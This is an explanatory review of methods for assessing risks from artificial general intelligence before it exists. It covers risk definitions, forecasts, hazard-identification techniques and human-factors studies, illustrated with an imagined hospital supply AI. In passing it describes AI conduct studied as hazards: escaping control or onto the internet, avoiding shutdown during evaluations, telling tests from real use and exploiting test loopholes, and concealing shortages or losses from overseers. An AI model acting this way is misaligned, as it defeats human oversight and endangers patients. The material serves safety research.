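# Anticipating harms from artificial general intelligence before systems are built

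## Why assess a system that does not exist yet

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs at least as well as humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks, such as analysing data, writing and programming. Before anyone builds such a system, several research groups are trying to work out how it could cause harm, so that engineers and governments have time to design protections. Some of their methods come from philosophy and computer science, where people debate what very capable machines would do. Others come from safety engineering, which the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries have used for decades to look for possible accidents before they happen.

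Writers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis with more than 100 expert contributors, reserve the term for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, use it for human-level intelligence and anything above, and expect AGI to outdo people in every respect. Studying a machine about as able as a good engineer will reveal different dangers from studying one that outthinks everybody, even if both are called AGI.

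### Hazard, risk and safeguard

A hazard is a property, condition or state that can lead to harm. Risk combines what could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference with the ocean, which is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is very risky, but crossing on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* carries only a small risk because the ship is a safeguard, a measure that prevents or limits harm. They express this roughly as risk = hazard / safeguards, to show that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. Knowledge is also a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is safer than one who does not. On that view, an early study of AGI is already a modest safeguard if the right people read it.

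Their definition of risk, which Paté-Cornell (2025) still cites for quantitative work, comes down to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The analyst answers by writing a list. Each line holds a scenario $s_i$ (a described sequence of events leading from a hazard to a harm), its probability $p_i$ and the damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole list:

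$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common shorthand for this, "probability times consequence". Suppose one scenario has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, and another is certain to kill one person. Both have an expected toll of one death, but hardly anyone would call them the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick therefore keep probability and consequence separate. They sort the scenarios by severity and add up the probabilities, starting with the most severe. They define risk as the resulting curve, which shows the chance of suffering at least each level of damage. An analyst who is unsure of the probabilities needs a family of such curves.

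The scheme can be applied to AGI because it does not require an accident record. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, the measurable outcome of repeated trials, from probability, by which they mean a degree of belief. Nobody has a frequency for AGI disasters, but a degree of belief does not require one, and they describe probability as "the science of handling the lack of data". An analyst can therefore put a number on an unprecedented event, although the method does not ensure that the number is a good one.

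The list itself is a weaker point, because nobody can finish it. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, worried about the scenarios its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick concede the point and add a line, $s_{N+1}$, for everything missing from the list. The analyst then assigns that line a probability, based partly on the fact that nothing in it has happened so far. They also note that the gap is not an argument against reactors in particular, since the list for any alternative would be unfinished too. An absence of surprises is real evidence when reactors have run for years, but it is almost no evidence about a machine that nobody has built, and the added line may well hold most of that machine's risk.

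Much of the writing on AGI focuses on one hazard, misalignment, which is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its designers or users intended. It can arise without obvious carelessness. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that fitted all of its training but was not the one the researchers intended.

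People fear that this could lead to loss of control, where they can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Misalignment alone does not produce loss of control. Bengio and colleagues consider what a system can do, what it tends to do and where people have deployed it. A system with access to cloud computing, for instance, has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Misalignment is also not strictly necessary, since someone could instruct an obedient system to undermine control.

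### From a list of hazards to a decision

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the steps for managing risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The steps are based on the international standard ISO 31000. During planning, a team decides which system it is looking at, what the system is for and how much risk would be too much. It then identifies hazards, the events they could cause and the safeguards already in place. During analysis, it estimates how likely and how severe those events are. During evaluation, it compares the estimates with the limit set during planning and decides whether to accept the risk. If it does not accept the risk, it moves to mitigation and reduces the risk until it falls within the limit. The team repeats the process as the system changes. "Risk assessment" covers identification,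 analysis and evaluation, but not mitigation.

Standards define "risk" differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes positive effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues use the Guide 51 definition in substance, as does nearly everyone who works on AGI hazards.

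The first step of this routine, describing the system, is harder for AGI. The maker of a medical device can state what the device is for and what its boundaries are, but the developer of a general-purpose system can do neither with any confidence, because the uses depend on what customers ask of it and which tools they connect. Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing AI standards mostly address narrow systems, built for one task, and that frameworks for anticipating misuse are still immature. When an AGI exists only as an idea, the team has to invent the description before it can start.

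### The case for starting early

The general argument for early assessment predates worries about AGI. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control". Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is plain, he continued, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. This is partly because a technology's effects show only once people deploy it at scale, and by then companies, workers and users have an interest in keeping it as it is. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives the example of cars, millions of which were polluting the air before anybody began to clean them up.

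Taken strictly, the dilemma would make early assessment pointless, because it implies that no one can foresee the need for change at that stage. Collingridge's solution was to develop technologies that stay easy to correct, rather than to predict better. People who assess AGI in advance conclude instead that foresight is most useful when it is hardest to get, and that even a little is worth seeking.

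Some risks are easier to foresee than others. The UCLA article finds that societies have controlled technological risks fairly well where the technology was new but the causes of harm were familiar, as with air pollutants, or where precautions were built into the equipment and daily routine, as in aviation and nuclear power. They have done worse with newly identified causes of harm, with risks that depend heavily on how people and politics respond, and with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. AGI has all of these traits. It does share one advantage with nuclear power, where a few technically competent organisations run the dangerous facilities. Developing a leading AI system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the estimate of Bengio and colleagues, which keeps the number of developers small. But that advantage is lost for any model whose developer publishes it for download,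 because nobody can recall it.

Bengio and colleagues describe the problem for policymakers as an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve from month to month, while evidence about their effects takes longer to gather and major legislation usually takes years. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. For risks from capabilities that do not exist yet, the available evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Bengio and colleagues identify the lack of detailed threat models for loss of control as a gap. Testing finished systems cannot close this gap alone, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at finding loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability can therefore go unnoticed until after release.

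Some authors go further and argue that there will be only one chance to make AGI safe. McLean and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argue that an AGI that can redesign itself would improve so quickly that the first version and its safeguards would soon be obsolete. Engineers made aviation safe by investigating crashes and changing the aircraft, but if this argument is right, they could not do the same with AGI.

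The argument assumes that self-improvement is fast and that the first serious failure cannot be repaired. If either assumption is wrong, developers can learn from mistakes in the usual way. On a related question, McLean and colleagues note that Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagree about whether attempts to contain an AGI, or to give it safe goals, would fail. Preparation is justified even while experts disagree, provided there is a fair chance that developers will get only one attempt. In that event only work done beforehand would help, and most of that work would still be useful if they got more attempts.

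### What the formal literature held in 2020

In August 2020 McLean and colleagues searched three academic databases to find out how much peer-reviewed research addressed this concern. The search returned 136 records. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 11 articles and found 5 more in the bibliographies of those articles, for a total of 16.

Eight of the 16 were philosophical discussions. Five used modelling, including Bayesian models, predator–prey equations and a model of a race between developers. Two examined existing standards and laws, and one surveyed public attitudes. Only three of the 16 described what the AGI would do, and the other 13 dealt with a generic AGI with no stated tasks or goals.

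McLean and colleagues sorted the risks they found into six categories:

| Risk category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AGI removing itself from human control | Failures of containment during development, and loss of control afterwards |
| Unsafe goals | Goals that people give the AGI, or that it develops while improving itself |
| Development of unsafe AGI | A race to be first that ends in a poor-quality, unsafe system |
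| Poor ethics, morals and values | An AGI with no morals, the wrong ones or no capacity for moral reasoning |
| Inadequate management | Risk management and legal processes that cannot cope with AGI |
| Existential risks | Dangers to humanity as a whole |

The table is more useful as an index of what people had written about than as a list of hazards, because it mixes causes with outcomes. For example, a race between developers could produce unsafe goals, which could lead to an escape from control, which could threaten humanity. This single scenario would take up four rows.

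They also named five gaps: few modelling studies, little work on particular domains, almost no description of the systems under study, few peer-reviewed articles of any sort and no agreed vocabulary. Defence and healthcare were missing altogether, although a 2017 survey by Seth Baum had found military connections in 9 of 45 active AGI projects. The lack of system descriptions is the most damaging gap, because most formal methods of risk assessment require at least an account of the tasks and goals, and the more advanced ones also require a description of the surrounding system.

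McLean and colleagues' count of 16 excludes books, preprints and conference papers, although they acknowledge that computer scientists publish much of their new work at conferences. An earlier survey of catastrophic AGI risk by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had cited 314 sources, fewer than a third of them peer-reviewed journal articles. By 2020, then, people had thought a good deal about AGI risk but had hardly begun to turn that thinking into studies that a regulator or a safety engineer would recognise.

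### Who took up the work

A handful of groups have done most of the conversion. McLean belongs to a human-factors team at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, which specialises in how people and technical systems fail together and later analysed an imagined AGI for managing road transport. At the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, Anthony Barrett and Baum drew fault trees for a catastrophe involving superintelligence. Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that began in Oxford, looked at which techniques from other dangerous industries AGI developers could adopt. SaferAI, a French non-profit, works on numerical estimates of AI risk and on a risk management framework that draws on nuclear and aviation practice. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment has adapted probabilistic risk assessment,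 the nuclear industry's way of estimating how likely and how severe accidents are, to AI systems in general. Safety teams inside the developers also work on this. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 that describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

### How the time available has shrunk

The Sunshine Coast team seemed to have plenty of time when it began. *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, UniSC's public description of the project, gave the consensus as AGI by 2050, three decades away. McLean and colleagues cited estimates between 2040 and 2070 for AI passing human-level intelligence. The Australian Research Council funded the project for three years to design and test controls on the people who build AGI, on the AGI itself and on the wider systems around it.

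By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) notes. The AI Futures Project, which produced that scenario, has since revised its forecasts several times. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a developer would rather keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

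Forecasts then jumped in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such a system would count as AGI on any of the definitions above.

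An estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

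The forecast date is uncertain. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn of possible errors in the modelling, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Their methods yield dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several rely on figures about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of reactions a week later, reports that many sceptics remain. Even if the forecast is wrong by several years, very little of the time that the Sunshine Coast team had expected may be left. A three-year project that starts in December 2026 would end in December 2029, more than a year after the latest date in the forecast.

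Researchers have therefore begun to use the same methods to assess both imagined AGI, which someone must first describe, and developers' next models, which are also unfinished but have predecessors that people can test. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Signatories to the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act must also model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, brought together 22 experts to discuss what such methods should look like, and report that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

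## Finding hazards by scenarios, guidewords and lists

A risk assessment needs an initial list of things that could go wrong, and safety engineers have several ways to produce one. Most appear in IEC 31010, an international standard that catalogues risk assessment techniques. To compare their strengths and gaps, suppose a hospital buys an AGI to run its supplies. The supply AI reads patient records to forecast demand, orders drugs, blood and oxygen, negotiates with suppliers, pays them and sends stock to the wards on robot carts. The hospital has told it to prevent shortages and keep costs down. A supply manager approves large purchases and can switch the system off.

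### Forwards from a future, backwards from a harm

Scenario analysis starts with the conditions in which a system will operate. A team picks a few driving forces, events or trends that will shape the next few years, combines them into several different futures, and notes the risks that would arise in each. The simplest version combines two forces, each with two possible outcomes, to give four scenarios. For the supply AI, the team might ask whether hospitals buy such systems from many vendors or from one, and whether drugs are plentiful or scarce. With one vendor and scarce drugs, hundreds of copies of the same system detect the same warning signs on the same morning and try to buy the same antibiotic. Rich hospitals end up with a year's supply, leaving nothing for poor ones. No copy has malfunctioned, so an engineer who examined only one of them would miss the danger.

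Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, suggest that developers also use the technique for emergencies, such as a model being leaked or escaping onto the internet. A scenario can also serve as an early warning if events keep following it. But Koessler and Schuett point out that there is little evidence that scenarios made this way come true, and that the technique includes no guidance on which forces to choose. For example, a team that doesn't think of drug shortages will not find the rush for antibiotics.

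The fishbone method works in the opposite direction, from a harm back to its causes. The team writes the harm at the head of a fish-shaped diagram, draws a bone for each category of cause, and keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. Common categories are machinery, people, surroundings, methods, management and money. For the supply AI, the harm might be "a patient dies in surgery because there is no matching blood". Under machinery, the team might write that the AI counted expired blood as available. When they ask how that might occur, they could find that the stock database holds delivery dates but no expiry dates. Under management, they might write that the supply manager approved an order that was obviously too small, because she approves 200 a day and the last several thousand were fine.

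Koessler and Schuett suggest that developers ask the same questions about their own tests. For example, they could ask how a model might avoid being shut down during an evaluation. It might persuade a researcher, or act during a change of shift when nobody is watching. The method takes little time, but a fishbone diagram only shows causes leading in one direction. It can't show the loop in the manager's case, where she trusts the AI, so she checks less, sees fewer errors, and trusts it more.

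### Guidewords, what-if questions and parts

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, relies less on the participants' inspiration. The team divides the system into elements and writes down what each is supposed to do. A facilitator then reads out guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less", and for each one the team describes the deviation, its causes and its effects. Two elements of the supply AI are enough to show how it works:

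| Guideword | Blood sent to the operating theatre | Alerts sent to the supply manager |
|---|---|---|
| No | None arrives, because the AI sent it all to the emergency department | The AI finds a shortage and deals with it without telling anyone |
| More | The surplus expires in the theatre's fridge while other wards run short | The manager gets so many alerts that she stops reading them |
| Less | There is enough for a routine operation but not for a haemorrhage | The alert mentions the shortage but not that the AI caused it |

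The guidewords are crude, but they prompt people to consider cases they would not have raised themselves, such as the silent repair in the top right corner. HAZOP looks for departures from the intended design, so it can miss harms like the antibiotic rush, in which every copy of the supply AI does what its hospital asked.

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a simpler alternative to a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The facilitator combines "what if?" with prompts such as timing and amount to form questions like "What if the oxygen comes a day late?" or "What if the AI orders ten times too much?" Plain what-if analysis has no prompts, so the group comes up with its own questions.

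In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team records how each part of a system could fail, why, what would follow and which safeguards exist. The team may also score how critical each failure is. This method suits the robot carts, whose batteries can die, and the stock database, which can lose a record, but it suits the AI much less well. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with a power grid, where an engineer can diagram the generators, lines and breakers and combine their known failure rates. Nobody can yet divide a large neural network into parts in this way. The same network forecasts, negotiates and places orders, so the most important component would have only one row in an FMEA worksheet.

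### The first broad review for AGI companies

Koessler and Schuett's review was the first to cover a wide range of these techniques for companies trying to build AGI. They started with the IEC 31010 standard and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories by reading guidelines and textbooks and consulting risk managers. They found more than 100 techniques, although the standard already contained most of the popular ones.

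They removed techniques that cover only a company's own losses, that leave out rare disasters, that check whether people perform routine tasks correctly, or that engineers developed to test the reliability of hardware. They removed value at risk for the first two reasons, because it estimates only what a bank itself could lose in normal markets. Of the rest, they favoured techniques that can handle interactions between events, bring together people with different knowledge and be used to look ahead. They also preferred qualitative techniques because catastrophic AI risks are so hard to quantify, though they think developers should at least try.

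Koessler and Schuett kept ten techniques and "strongly recommend" three of them: risk taxonomies, which sort risks into categories; the Delphi technique, in which experts revise anonymous estimates over several rounds; and risk matrices, which plot severity against likelihood. They "recommend" four others: scenario analysis; the fishbone method; bow tie diagrams, which show the safeguards around an unwanted event; and causal mapping, in which a group draws events and connects them with arrows. They only "encourage" the remaining three: checklists; System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers failures of supervision; and cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how each event would change the chances of the others.

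Koessler and Schuett list HAZOP, FMEA, what-if analysis and SWIFT in their appendix of rejected techniques. They class HAZOP and FMEA as traditional hardware methods that may be too simple for risks with many interacting causes. They consider what-if analysis implicit in the fishbone method, which they prefer to SWIFT because it gives participants more freedom.

Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Koessler and Schuett kept the fishbone method even though they say it also fails on interacting causes. Working without guidewords helps only a group that still has ideas. Researchers had also adapted HAZOP to computer vision as early as 2015, in work that the review cites. Koessler and Schuett say that developers should reconsider the hardware techniques if AI systems become part of critical infrastructure, and a hospital's supply of blood and oxygen surely qualifies. A team assessing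 the supply AI would do well to hold a HAZOP session on everything around the model and use other methods for the model itself.

Koessler and Schuett write that their review's recommendations will be obvious to risk managers outside AI and will not be sufficient for catastrophic risks from AI. They cite a survey of 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98% agreed that AGI companies should assess risks before deploying a model, and 94% that they should also do so before training one.

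### What developers have taken up

Two years later, developers had publicly adopted little of this. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) looked at the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. These mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. The companies may do more than they publish, but outsiders cannot check unpublished work.

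Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that most published scenarios cover a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and don't trace the full chain from hazard to harm. Ziosi and colleagues add that company frameworks focus more on what a model can do and tends to do than on the tools, permissions and surroundings it has when deployed. A company using such a framework would carefully test the supply AI's knowledge of drugs but hardly examine its authority to spend money.

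It is also unclear which hazardous events developers should put on the list, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of the safety arguments that developers make for their models. For example, specialists have long accepted that giving a system the wrong goal is a hazard, but it is uncertain whether this applies to every system or only to a superintelligent system that is deliberately scheming. The hospital's order to "keep costs down" is a slightly wrong goal. An assessor who counts wrong goals as hazards only in scheming superintelligences would leave it off the list, and the supply AI could go on buying too little blood.

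### Long lists and what they leave out

Taxonomies are used much more widely. Risk managers derive a taxonomy from data and a typology from concepts. There is no data on catastrophes from AI, so Koessler and Schuett suggest typologies for the catastrophes and taxonomies for their causes, about which some evidence exists.

A good classification can reveal a gap. Koessler and Schuett reproduce a grid from researchers at Google DeepMind that sorts published accounts of AI catastrophe by why the system is misaligned and how disaster follows. The system may exploit flaws in the goal people gave it, learn the wrong goal in training (like the agent that ignored the coin), or do both. Disaster may follow because one AI seeks power or because several AIs interact. Two of the six cells contained only a question mark, and both involved several interacting AIs with wrongly learned goals. A small-scale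 case for one of those cells could be copies of the supply AI that all learned in training that full shelves please the manager, and so hoard antibiotics together.

The largest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks (*The AI risk repository*, 2026). They classify each risk by how, when and why it arises, and by subject. The subject classification had 7 domains and 23 subdomains as of the repository's *Repository Updates* (2024). Others can build on this scheme. The repository's researchers worked with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to sort more than 1,000 governance documents by risk and by several other taxonomies (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

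When the MIT AI Risk Repository first appeared, with just over 700 risks, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough single framework overlooked about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks. The share of real dangers missing from any one framework is probably larger, because the comparison covers only risks that somebody had already written down. The list was still growing in 2025, when the repository's *Repository Update* added nine frameworks and about 200 new risk categories.

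Readers also can't infer from the total of 1,725 entries how many distinct hazards people have found or how many remain. Slattery and colleagues built the repository partly because writers use the same word for different problems and several words for the same problem, so two entries may describe one hazard.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness when there is no empirical data to check them against. Koessler and Schuett write that a taxonomy "will most likely miss some risks or risk sources", and they advise developers to keep at least two typologies of catastrophic risk and review them every few months. A hospital team that has checked off 23 subdomains will feel that it has finished, even if no one has considered what happens when every hospital in the region buys the same product.

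### Indexing hazards by aspects of the system

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, acknowledge that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, so they propose an index instead. Assessors go through the properties of the system under study and ask what harm each could lead to. This makes them look for hazards where no one has yet reported any. The method adapts the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessment.

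The index has four categories, and the supply AI has entries in all of them. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as plan and negotiate. Domain knowledge is what it knows, here about drugs and hospital logistics. Affordances are the inputs, permissions and surroundings that let it act, including its bank account and its carts. Impact domains are the parts of people's lives, society and nature that could be harmed. These categories divide into ten groups and then about 60 "aspects", with clusters of hazards and individual hazards below them. Wisakanto and colleagues aim for broad coverage down to the level of aspects, but the individual hazards are only examples, and assessors must add their own. Some categories overlap on purpose, because real hazards usually fall under more than one.

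In bottleneck analysis, assessors imagine each aspect at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. If the supply AI became a superb negotiator, with no new knowledge or permissions, it might win exclusive contracts that left neighbouring hospitals without stock. Assessors also look for harms from competence, where a system succeeds at something nobody wants, and from incompetence, where it fails at something people do want. Cornering the market in antibiotics is a harm from competence, and HAZOP would tend to miss it. Miscounting expired blood is a harm from incompetence. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms. Assessors also consider aspects in pairs because, for example, skill at negotiation matters more in a system that can also sign contracts.

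Assessors next turn each hazard into a pathway and trace it in both directions. Working forwards, they follow the supply AI's negotiating skill to exclusive contracts, then to empty shelves at a neighbouring hospital, cancelled operations and deaths. Working backwards, they start with deaths from untreated infections across a region and ask what would have to happen first. Many hospitals would have to run out of supplies at once, so they would have to buy in the same way at the same time, which could happen if they all relied on the same model. The backward search shows that the vendor's market share matters, which studying the AI's abilities would not reveal.

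Assessors can work out how harm spreads between steps by using a set of 26 "propagation operators", named mechanisms by which a risk grows or changes as it passes through society. "Accumulation" means that small harms add up to a large one. "Correlation" means that many users or copies make the same decision, as in the antibiotic rush. "Entrainment" covers ways in which people become bound to a system. For example, pharmacists who have not placed an order by hand for five years may be unable to do so when the manager switches the AI off. Applying an operator to an existing pathway often produces a new pathway.

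### From pathways to a report card

Assessors then give each scenario a severity level and a likelihood level. The levels are broad because exact figures for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. The six severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with parallel scales for money, jobs and other losses. Likelihood has nine levels, most of which span a factor of ten. The highest covers probabilities from 1 in 10 to certainty, and the lowest covers those below 1 in a trillion.

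To estimate a likelihood, assessors break the pathway into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give this simplified formula for misuse:

$$P(\text{harmful scenario}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misused} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm occurs} \mid \text{misused})$$

The bar means "given that". Suppose a gang wants the supply AI to divert opioids and hide the losses from auditors. The assessors put the chance that the AI can do this at 50%. If it can, they put the chance that someone at the hospital misuses it this year at 2%. If that happens, they put the chance of at least 20 overdose deaths at 30%. Multiplying these gives 0.003, or about 1 in 330, which falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The severity is level 2.

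The steps have to allow for dependence and for the number of opportunities, both of which can greatly change the answer. If 500 hospitals use the same model and each faces these odds, treating them as independent gives a 78% chance of at least one such disaster in a year. But because they share a model, either all the copies have the ability or none do. The correct figure, if the hospitals are otherwise independent, is 0.5 × (1 − 0.994⁵⁰⁰), or about 48%. With either figure, using the model in 500 hospitals instead of one moves the scenario up two likelihood bands.

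A fixed table converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, so that harmless scenarios don't lower the rating of a group that contains a serious one. It also summarises the results under six kinds of breakdown in society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or of public health. The card comes with a grid that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and a log of the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. When assessors disagree widely, they compare their reasoning, and the highest remaining estimate goes on the card.

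Reporting the maximum score is cautious, but it could make a system look more dangerous after a thorough assessment than after a hasty one. Every estimate contains some error, so the more scenarios a team writes, the more likely it is that one of them gets an inflated score, which then goes on the card. Each card carries a code for the depth of the assessment, and anyone comparing two systems should check that the codes match.

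### More scenarios than anyone can analyse

The obvious criticism is that this approach replaces an incomplete list with an unmanageably long one. Sixty aspects make nearly 1,800 pairs and more than 34,000 sets of three, before anyone applies a propagation operator. No team could write a scenario for each, let alone estimate its probability.

Wisakanto and colleagues offer 11 versions of the procedure, and the one they recommend for standard use scores the ten groups, which make only 45 pairs, rather than every aspect. For combinations of three or more, they advise starting with known or imagined threats rather than working through every combination. They deliberately chose breadth over depth because they think "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems right for a first pass over an unfamiliar system. Even a rough estimate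 for the antibiotic rush would prompt the hospital to ask its vendor about it, which a precise failure rate for the carts would not do.

The number of scenarios is therefore manageable, but choosing among them is harder. Assessors decide which pathways to pursue from their first impression of how severe the harm could be, helped by published accounts of prominent threats. This favors familiar risks, a tendency the index was meant to counter. Assessors have no fixed rule for when to stop, but they must record why they thought they had sampled enough. Wisakanto and colleagues also acknowledge that the worked examples may anchor people's thinking, and that the method may require too many resources when time is short.

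The index still has an advantage over a flat list, because its gaps are visible. If nobody has considered the supply AI's control over physical objects, the row for it is blank, whereas a database of 1,725 entries has no blank rows to show what is missing. However, a single weak hazard is enough to fill the row, and on the card it may look like a row that somebody examined properly. It is not yet known whether different teams would find the same hazards. When Wisakanto and colleagues published the framework, its workbook was an alpha version in its first user tests, and they left studies of its coverage and consistency for later.

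### Events without precedent

Even with a perfect index, people have to imagine what belongs in each row, and they usually start with what has happened before. International guidance on AI risk advises teams to consult incident reports on similar systems, usability studies and interviews with experts. Teams can find incident reports in two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many such databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may capture the events that drew the most attention rather than the most probable or the most severe.

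A hospital death that reached the newspapers would probably enter a database, but a strange order that a pharmacist noticed and cancelled probably would not, although the order might be a better clue to what the supply AI will do next. The antibiotic rush could not appear in any database until many hospitals had bought the same system, and by then the system would be expensive to change.

Teams also lack experience with the safeguards they list next to each hazard. In older industries, engineers know from long use how often a valve or an alarm fails. Ziosi and colleagues note that many safeguards for frontier AI are too new to have such a record. A team that writes "the manager can switch it off" therefore has little basis for saying how often that would work.

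They consider it an open problem how to search systematically for events with no historical precedent. They class this as a challenge to traditional risk management rather than a failure to apply it, so developers could follow the existing standards fully and still not solve it.

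## Imagining a future system and breaking its links

Because AGI has no precedents, the human-factors team at the University of the Sunshine Coast invents a system to study. The team describes one future AGI in one job, including its tasks, the people around it and the information they exchange, and then asks what would go wrong if each exchange failed. The team has done this for a road network and a combat aircraft. Its 2021 review had found that hardly anyone writing about AGI risk described what the AGI would do, and the team did these studies to try to fill that gap.

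### Studying work that nobody does yet

An envisioned world is a detailed description of a future system and its surroundings, written so that people can analyse it as if it existed. Human-factors researchers call the difficulty of building one the "envisioned world problem". Dekker and Woods faced this problem in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), which studied "free flight", a plan to let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Air traffic controllers would become "managers by exception" and step in only when something went wrong.

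No such control room existed, and evidence from existing ones might not apply. If Dekker and Woods had waited for engineers to finish the design, it would have been much harder to change, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. Instead they gave four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot a map of the future airspace, a mock radar picture and faked pages from future manuals. Then they introduced an incident that could happen in any era. In one exercise, two streams of traffic were crossing when an aircraft that had just begun to climb lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude. The group had to solve the problem under the new rules.

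The controllers failed at a job that had looked easy on paper. One wanted to take direct control of every incoming aircraft, but the others thought they could never manage so many at once. If every pilot had announced every manoeuvre, the messages would have overwhelmed the controllers. If the controllers had taken over only a few aircraft, they might have steered them into the rest. They talked themselves out of doing anything. Dekker and Woods concluded that a manager by exception is in a double bind, because early on there is too little evidence to justify stepping in, and by the time there is enough, it may be too late to help.

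According to Dekker and Woods, the validity of an exercise like this depends on whether the problems reflect real weaknesses of the future system and whether the participants bring real expertise to them. Resemblance to a real control room doesn't establish its validity. The same two criteria also suit exercises about an imagined AGI.

### Hierarchies, networks and broken links

The Sunshine Coast team's first paper on the subject, *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (Salmon, Carden and Hancock, 2021), examined how human factors could help to design an AGI safely. It used the example of "Prometheus", a fictional AGI from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. The team reviewed fifteen categories of human-factors method and concluded that all of them could contribute, although some would need extending first. Because that conclusion includes every category, it doesn't help anyone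 choose between methods. The team's later studies rely mainly on two, work domain analysis and EAST.

Work domain analysis describes what a system is for and what it has to work with, without specifying how anyone does the job. The analyst draws an "abstraction hierarchy", usually with five levels: the system's purposes, the values by which people judge its success, its general functions, the processes its physical objects can carry out, and the objects themselves. Lines connect each item to the items above it, which show why it is there, and to the items below it, which show how the system achieves it.

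In a hierarchy for the hospital's supply AI, the purpose might be to get patients the treatment they need. The values might include low cost, few shortages and a fair share for neighbouring hospitals. One function would be forecasting demand, which requires reading patient records stored in a database. An inventory of parts would include the database but not fairness to the neighbouring hospitals.

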